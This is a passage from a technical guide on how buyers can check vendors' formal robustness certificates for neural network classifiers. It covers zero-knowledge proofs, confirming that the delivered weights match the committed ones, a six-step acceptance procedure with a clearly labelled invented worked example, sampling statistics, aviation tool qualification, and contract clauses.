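| PANDA, 20 | ReLU | 23 | 1.0 | 3 |
| PANDA, 2 layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 102 | 4.6 | 9 |
| PANDA, 3 layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 226 | 9.6 | 17 |
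| PANDA, 3 layers of 1,024 | tanh | 334 | 14.3 | 32 |

The networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons have 2.9 million weights and classify MNIST digits. On the ReLU version, CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds, and the proof takes about 500 times as long. The vendor would need about 63 hours on one core to produce proofs for 1,000 images, and the acquirer would need under three hours to check them. The proofs would take up 17 gigabytes. Most of the proving time goes into table lookups, which handle the comparisons.

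An acquirer can't yet rely on PANDA when the weights must stay secret. The released program uses simpler versions of the cryptographic methods, which don't hide the weights, and Zhong and colleagues warn against using it on confidential models. They expect the versions that do hide the weights to be slower by only a small constant factor.

PANDA also has a soundness problem, because it replaces real numbers with integers, mostly of 14 bits, and nobody has proved that its bounds remain valid after rounding. Zhong and colleagues describe a rounding step that always rounds down. If the true upper bound on a rival's lead is 0.4 of a unit, rounding it down gives 0, which passes the test even though the rival may win. In their experiments, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 1% on the ReLU digit networks and by up to 6.3% with tanh. Azkaban, another system from 2026, accounts for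 this rounding, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces much larger proofs.

PANDA can prove only what CROWN proves without splitting. On the two-neuron network, the straight-line bounds guarantee only a margin of at least 0, although the true minimum is 1. The network would still pass, because PANDA's definition of robustness accepts a tie. The public statement can also require a positive margin, and an acquirer should use that option to leave room for rounding, but this network would then fail even if the required margin were small.

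PANDA also reveals the architecture. That may suit an acquirer, who needs the architecture to plant counterexamples or look for layers that a verifier handles wrongly. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) shows how to hide the architecture, which would rule out those tests.

A Lipschitz certificate may be easier to prove in zero knowledge because most of the work happens once per network. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, using efficient zero-knowledge methods for the spectral norm, on which the Lipschitz constant depends. However, it proves a statement about the model's overall fairness and does not prove anything about the box of inputs around a particular picture.

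An acquirer should also check what a zero-knowledge proof establishes. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* avoids the computation that exact verification requires by using verifiable random choices and ordinary runs of the network. The result is closer to a test whose results the vendor can't fake than to a proof for every input in the box.

If the acquirer's pictures are secret too, the two sides can compute the bounds jointly. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting every number into two random-looking shares, one for each side. The system took between 0.1 and 200 seconds and always reached the same verdict as ordinary CROWN. But it assumes that both sides follow the protocol and doesn't tie the vendor to particular weights, so it offers no defence against a vendor who cheats.

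For now, zero-knowledge certificates look feasible for small fully connected networks, but they leave rounding unresolved and lack the branch and bound that harder properties need. None of these results covers a realistic image classifier. An acquirer who needs an answer soon will usually do better with a laboratory or, if that isn't possible, attested hardware.

### Whether the delivered system contains the committed weights

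Under all three arrangements, the vendor can have one network checked and install another. How well the acquirer can test for this depends on who has access to the delivered machine.

The laboratory can test this most directly by reading the network file from that machine and comparing its hash with the one in the report. If the vendor installed a converted or compiled file, the laboratory must also check the conversion. Protected hardware can also hash the network file each time the system starts and sign the result. The signature must cover the program that produces the answers, because otherwise the vendor could load the right file and ignore it.

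With a zero-knowledge proof, the commitment usually won't match the hash of the ONNX file. PANDA, for example, commits to the weights after converting them to integers. Someone who can see the weights, or a program on protected hardware, has to confirm once that the commitment and the hash come from the same network. Otherwise the vendor needs a further proof that they do.

If nobody outside the vendor may read the file, the acquirer can pick pictures that the vendor can't predict, record the delivered machine's scores, and ask the vendor to prove what scores the committed network gives for the same pictures. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a system for such proofs, which show that a model's output is correct without revealing the weights. The two sets of scores should agree to within the rounding error, or exactly if the vendor deploys the integer network itself.

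Comparing scores is much more sensitive than comparing classes, because two separately trained networks almost never give the same scores. If the delivered system differs from the committed network on 1% of pictures, a test on 300 random pictures will miss the difference about 5% of the time. But a network with a hidden switch, like the one that reacts to a single bright pixel, gives the same scores until somebody triggers it. No practical number of random pictures would expose the switch, so for a high-stakes system the acquirer should insist on having someone it trusts read the installed file.

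The contract should record the commitment and require a new commitment and new proofs for every update. It should also require the vendor to keep the committed file and the random string, so that if the system later fails, a court or laboratory can open the commitment and compare the committed network with the deployed one.

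## Deciding whether to accept a vendor's certificate

The checks described so far cover different parts of the trusted base, so an acquirer needs several of them. Their order also matters, because if the acquirer checks 600 proofs and then discovers that the vendor has delivered a different network, it has to start again.

### Six steps

The steps that can invalidate all the later work come first. The procedure assumes that the acquirer, or a laboratory working for it, can read the weights.

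1. **Fix the network file and the environment.** Record the hashes and versions, and accept no changes until the evaluation ends. Run the named inputs on the delivered machine and strike out any claim whose input it already misclassifies.
2. **Write the property files.** Work from the contract, without using the vendor's files.
3. **Attack the network in the deployment environment.** Search every claimed box for counterexamples.
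4. **Check every proof** against the acquirer's own property files.
5. **Recompute the claims that have no accepted proof,** using a verifier that shares no code with the vendor's.
6. **Count every remaining claim as uncertified.**

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the file and environment | A swapped, converted or updated network | False claims about the right network |
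| Write the property files | A wrong radius, label or preprocessing step, a missing rival class, an empty region | Mistakes in the contract and in the acquirer's own files |
| Attack | False claims with counterexamples that are easy to find, whatever the cause | Counterexamples in very small regions |
| Check proofs | Bugs and rounding errors in the verifier | Errors in translating the network into equations, and rounding in the deployed network if the proved margin is too small |
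| Recompute | Bugs that only the vendor's verifier has | Mistakes that both tools make |
| Count the rest as uncertified | Claims that rest only on the vendor's word | Nothing further, but it also discards true claims |

The acquirer should choose the named inputs if it can. A vendor who knows them in advance can train the network to be robust only around those inputs. The vendor needs them to run its verifier, so the acquirer should record the network's hash before handing them over. The next version of the network will need new inputs. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers keep an independent test set that has no instance in common with the developers' data, and they don't share it with the developers.

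Whoever writes the property files has to decide whether to allow pixel values outside the valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1, the box around a black pixel runs from −0.1 to 0.1, but no camera produces a negative value. Cordeiro and colleagues print a specification that admits only valid images, which shortens this range to 0 to 0.1. The contract should specify which range applies, because otherwise the acquirer may present an image that cannot occur as a counterexample to the claim.

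The vendor's proofs use the vendor's property files, which may differ from the acquirer's. A proof still covers the acquirer's property if the vendor's input box contains the acquirer's and every output that counts as a failure in the acquirer's file also counts as one in the vendor's.

Most attacks need gradients, which show how each score responds to each pixel, and a chip that runs an 8-bit network may not provide them. The acquirer can search for attacks using a copy of the network on an ordinary computer, but then needs to run the most promising inputs on the delivered machine. In a passage on simulation, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on the intended operating system and processors.

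If a counterexample's margin is below zero by more than the rounding error, the claim is false and something in the vendor's process went wrong. If the margin is within the rounding error of zero, the acquirer still removes the claim from the list but can't conclude that the verifier is faulty.

The attack should include the boxes that have proofs. If it finds a clear counterexample in a box whose proof the checker accepted, the error is in the acquirer's own procedure, perhaps in the translation into equations. The acquirer can't rely on the other proofs until it has found the cause.

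Recomputing the remaining claims takes less preparation than it used to. The competition's rules require each team to supply scripts that install its tool and run it on a given network and property within a given time limit. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues also published the evaluation platform, which anyone can set up on their own server, so a confidential network can stay on site. With a limit of six minutes per claim, 220 claims take at most 22 hours on one machine. Claims whose proofs the checker rejected should also be recomputed.

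### An invented example

In this invented example, a contract specifies 1,000 test pictures and a radius. The vendor claims that its network is certified on 820 of them. The vendor supplies proofs for 600 of those and only its verifier's "unsat" answers for the other 220.

The attack finds clear counterexamples to two claims, neither of which has a proof. The proof checker accepts 594 proofs and rejects six. The second verifier then confirms 170 of the 220 claims without proofs, and runs out of time on the six claims whose proofs were rejected.

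| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Proof accepted | 594 |
| No proof, re-established by the second verifier | 170 |
| Proof rejected, not re-established | 6 |
| No proof, not re-established | 50 |
| Total | 820 |

The acquirer accepts 594 + 170 = 764 of the 1,000 pictures, or 76.4% instead of the vendor's 82%. Of the vendor's other 56 claims, two are false and 54 are undecided. Many of the 54 may be true, so the number of true claims is between 764 and 818, provided the acquirer's own checks are right.

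The two counterexamples are more serious than the lower percentage, because they show that the vendor's verifier or its inputs were wrong. To narrow down the cause, the acquirer first checks whether each point is a counterexample under the vendor's own property file. If not, the file is wrong. If so, the acquirer uses the vendor's software to run the point through the network file that the vendor analysed. If the network misclassifies the point there, the verifier returned a false "unsat". If the network classifies it correctly, the delivered network or its environment differs from the vendor's.

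The vendor should then explain the fault and identify every other certificate it could affect. Until it does, its "unsat" answers do not count as evidence, and the 54 undecided claims stay uncertified. The vendor can still get these claims certified by supplying proofs or repairing its verifier, but the acquirer would have to check the new results in the same way.

The 764 accepted claims don't depend on the vendor's verifier, so they remain accepted for now. But the second verifier may have the same fault, which would put 170 of them in doubt. To test this, the acquirer can run the second verifier on the two refuted boxes with that verifier's attack switched off. If it returns "unknown", the acquirer has learned little. If it returns "unsat", it is unsound, and the number of accepted claims drops to 594.

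Whether 764 is enough depends on the contract, and the two sides should agree on a threshold before the evaluation starts. This network passes with a threshold of 750, but the acquirer would still have good reason to delay acceptance until the vendor explains the two false claims, especially if the same verifier approved other parts of the system.

### Checking a random sample

Checking every proof and recomputing every other claim may take too long if the vendor makes tens of thousands of claims. The acquirer can check a random sample instead. If 1% of a very long list of claims would fail the check, the chance that 299 randomly chosen ones all pass is

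0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

If 1% of the vendor's claims would fail a check, the chance that 299 randomly chosen claims all pass is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The chance is even lower if more than 1% would fail. If all 299 pass, the acquirer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the claims would fail. (With 298 claims the chance is 0.05004, which is slightly too high.) In general, the number of claims to check is the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05, where p is the failure rate to rule out. This is roughly 3/p, so ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 claims and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

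A sample of 299 claims is enough for a list of any length, and a short list needs fewer. For the 820 claims in the example, a sample of 232 is enough if the acquirer never draws the same claim twice.

The acquirer can also decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which requires 473 claims, or two, which requires 628. It must not start with 299 claims, see one failure, and then extend the sample to 473, because that gives the vendor two chances to pass and lowers the confidence to about 92%.

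The check has to be sound. If the checking is done by a second verifier with a bug, 299 passes show only that few claims would fail that verifier. The vendor must also be unable to predict the sample, so it should hand over the final list of claims first. The two sides can then draw the sample together, for example with dice.

Drawing the sample before the vendor produces any proofs can save the vendor a lot of work, because it then has to prove only the claims in the sample. At five hours per proof, 299 proofs take about 62 days on one processor core, while 10,000 take 5.7 years. A sampled claim counts as a failure if the vendor can't produce a proof for it.

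In the invented example, a sample of 299 would contain about 20 of the 56 claims that fail, so the vendor would certainly not pass. But there is a 40% chance that the sample would contain neither of the two claims with counterexamples, so the acquirer should still attack every box, which takes little compute. The sample would also give the acquirer only an estimate that about 7% of the claims fail, not a list of the 764 certified pictures. Sampling suits an acquirer who wants to accept or reject the whole list and can tolerate a few false claims. An attacker needs only one false claim, and a list of 10,000 claims of which fewer than 1% are false can still contain 99 false ones.

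### Tool qualification in civil aviation

Aviation has long had rules for programs that replace human checking. DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion document on tools. *Qualification* is how an applicant gets official credit for using a tool.

A tool needs qualification when nobody otherwise verifies its output and the tool has "eliminated, reduced, or automated" design assurance processes in the standards. Summaries of the rule often omit the second condition, which the training firm AFuzion gives in its *DO-330 Introduction*. Verifying the output removes the need for qualification, but only if the applicant follows DO-178C's own verification process, so a quick look at the log is not enough. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, likewise tells customers that such tools need qualification unless people review their output.

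If a vendor offers a certificate in addition to all the robustness tests it would have run anyway, the verifier needs no qualification, because it replaces none of those tests. If the vendor drops some tests because the verifier returned "unsat", the verifier needs qualification unless something else verifies those results.

A proof checker could check the verifier's output. The acquirer would then depend on the checker's output, so the checker would need qualification instead of the verifier. Qualifying the checker would be much less work, since research verifiers change every year and a checker rarely has to. The aviation authority would have to agree to this reading of the qualification rule.

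DO-330 has five qualification levels, and Rapita Systems notes that the testing for level 1 approaches what DO-178C requires for the most critical flight software. A vendor that says "our verifier is qualified" should therefore state the level. It should also name the system, because DO-178C defines qualification for a specific airborne system. The acquirer should also read the requirements the vendor qualified the tool against. If those requirements define soundness in exact arithmetic, a qualified verifier can still produce false certificates because of rounding.

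European rules follow the same approach. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants submit tool qualification data to the agency where DO-330 applies. Buyers outside aviation can also use the process, which *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* describes as independent of the domain. That paper covers both commercial and in-house tools.

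### Standards for neural networks

The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is meant for developers, not buyers, and it calls the property in a robustness certificate *stability*. A developer who follows the standard must define at least the inputs, the outputs and the stability property, and must establish the property over the whole set of inputs, not only for examples. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

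None of the standard's headings covers the soundness or qualification of tools, so a vendor who cites the standard should still explain how it tested its verifier. The introduction describes an approach that starts with a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system". A model in exact arithmetic leaves out rounding, so it doesn't fit this description. But the introduction sets no requirements, so an acquirer who wants rounding included has to write that into the contract.

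The standard helps buyers compare bids, but the comparison is accurate only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and objective. If one vendor certifies 82% of pictures at radius 0.05 and another certifies 76% at radius 0.1, the percentages don't show whose network is more robust.

European aviation guidance on machine learning is still being developed. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. EASA's earlier guidance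 sets objectives for machine learning but doesn't specify the tools or methods developers should use to meet them.

The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is also a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. An acquirer that signs a contract before publication can't cite ED-324 as a finished standard, but it can require the vendor to review the certificate once the final text appears.

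The draft standard ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's slides *AI-based Tooling* (2026). The slides are about tools that use AI themselves, so the appendix may not apply to a verifier that doesn't use AI.

### US defence test guidance

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while a system is being built, recommends formal methods as an addition to physical tests. If a developer has used formal methods, government testers need to know enough to judge whether it applied them properly. If the testers use formal methods themselves, they need real expertise and must be able to obtain and install the tools. The guidebook also describes formal methods as repeatable, meaning that others can check whether someone applied the method correctly and whether the conclusion is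 valid. An acquirer could cite this passage when asking for logs and proof files.

In a short section of its guidebook on rounding, the Department of Defense warns that most formal methods assume real numbers, while many networks use low-precision floating-point numbers. The solutions it cites date from 2010 to 2015, and it says the later ones had trouble with larger networks. Its example of what verifiers can handle is a 10,000-neuron network that Neurify verified in 2018. Zombori and colleagues later fooled several verifiers, including Neurify, so the example gives little reason to trust the tool's answers.

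The guidebook's section on formal methods doesn't explain how to test whether a verifier is sound. Neither that section nor the one on contracting mentions proof files.

DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing under realistic conditions, is more useful on access. Test organisations are to help programme managers write contracts that give access to the models, including their trained parameters, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's results. They must also consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another platform. The manual lists differential testing among the advances that tests should draw on, which gives an acquirer some support for running a second verifier. But its procedures don't mention formal verification. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train controllers, even though small controllers are among the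 networks for which proofs are most feasible. A separate Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems.

### Evidence a contract could require

An acquirer will probably have to write its own clauses about verifiers. The table lists evidence the acquirer could require, with the strongest objection a vendor or budget officer is likely to raise.

| Evidence | Strongest objection |
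|---|---|
| The network file with its weights, and the preprocessing code | The weights are the vendor's main asset, and some vendors won't bid. |
| A full description of the environment, and a new certificate after every change | Security updates can't wait for days of verification. |
| Certification on pictures that the acquirer reveals only after the vendor has fixed the network | The vendor can't predict how many will pass, so it will charge for the risk. |
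| A proof file with multipliers for every claim | No tool can produce one for a realistic image classifier. |
| A certified margin larger than a calculated rounding error | The vendor has to run the verifier again on a stricter property and will lose some true claims. |
| Permission to run the vendor's verifier on networks with planted counterexamples | Building the networks takes specialists, and the licence may not allow outsiders to use the tool. |
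| Confirmation by a second verifier of every claim without a proof | The second tool may be weaker, so the vendor loses true claims through no fault of its own. |
| An explanation of every counterexample | The vendor may use somebody else's verifier and be unable to find the bug. |

The objection to handing over the weights is partly about price. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests that asking for bids with different levels of disclosure may sometimes be worthwhile, while test staff estimate the time and money each level would save. An acquirer could ask for one price that includes the weights and another that gives only a laboratory access to them. If the laboratory would cost more than the acquirer would save by choosing the second option, the acquirer should buy the weights.

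The contract can allow a provisional period for security updates. The vendor installs the update at once, and the acquirer reruns the named inputs. If every score stays within the stated error limit, the system remains in use while the vendor renews the certificate. Passing this check doesn't prove that the certificate still holds, so the period should be short. A certificate whose error limit covers any order of operations may not need renewal, as long as the number format stays the same and the new software doesn't use routines the limit doesn't cover.

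The objection to proof files is correct for large networks, so a contract should require a proof for every claim only when the network is small. For larger networks, it can require proofs for the claims that have them.

Requiring a larger margin is worth losing some claims, because the lost claims are the ones that rounding could make false. A vendor that knows about the requirement before starting verification can verify only the stricter property, so the requirement adds little work.

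An acquirer who lacks the resources to build networks with planted counterexamples can use the test with enlarged boxes, which needs fewer resources. If the licence prevents the acquirer from running the tests, the vendor can run either one under supervision.

A second verifier that is too weak to check the vendor's claims is the hardest problem to solve fairly. Strong, independent tools are scarce, and the vendor may have chosen its verifier because no other tool could handle the network. The two sides should agree on the second tool and its time limit before the vendor bids, and try it on a similar network. After the evaluation, the vendor should also have a fixed period to support any claims the second tool couldn't settle, using a proof or a third tool. If the second verifier can handle almost none of the claims, the acquirer should treat the certificate as unconfirmed and base its decision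 on attacks and ordinary tests.

A vendor who can't repair someone else's verifier can still report the bug, stop using the affected version and certify the network again with another tool. That may be expensive, but the vendor chose the verifier and is better able than the acquirer to bear the cost.

The contract should also penalize false claims more heavily than missing ones. If the vendor loses only the claims that fail, it has an incentive to submit doubtful ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer in the competition earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool gains from answering only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. A contract could use the same ratio and deduct 15 accepted claims for each one that a counterexample refutes. The vendor in the invented example would then score 764 − 30 = 734 and miss a threshold of 750.
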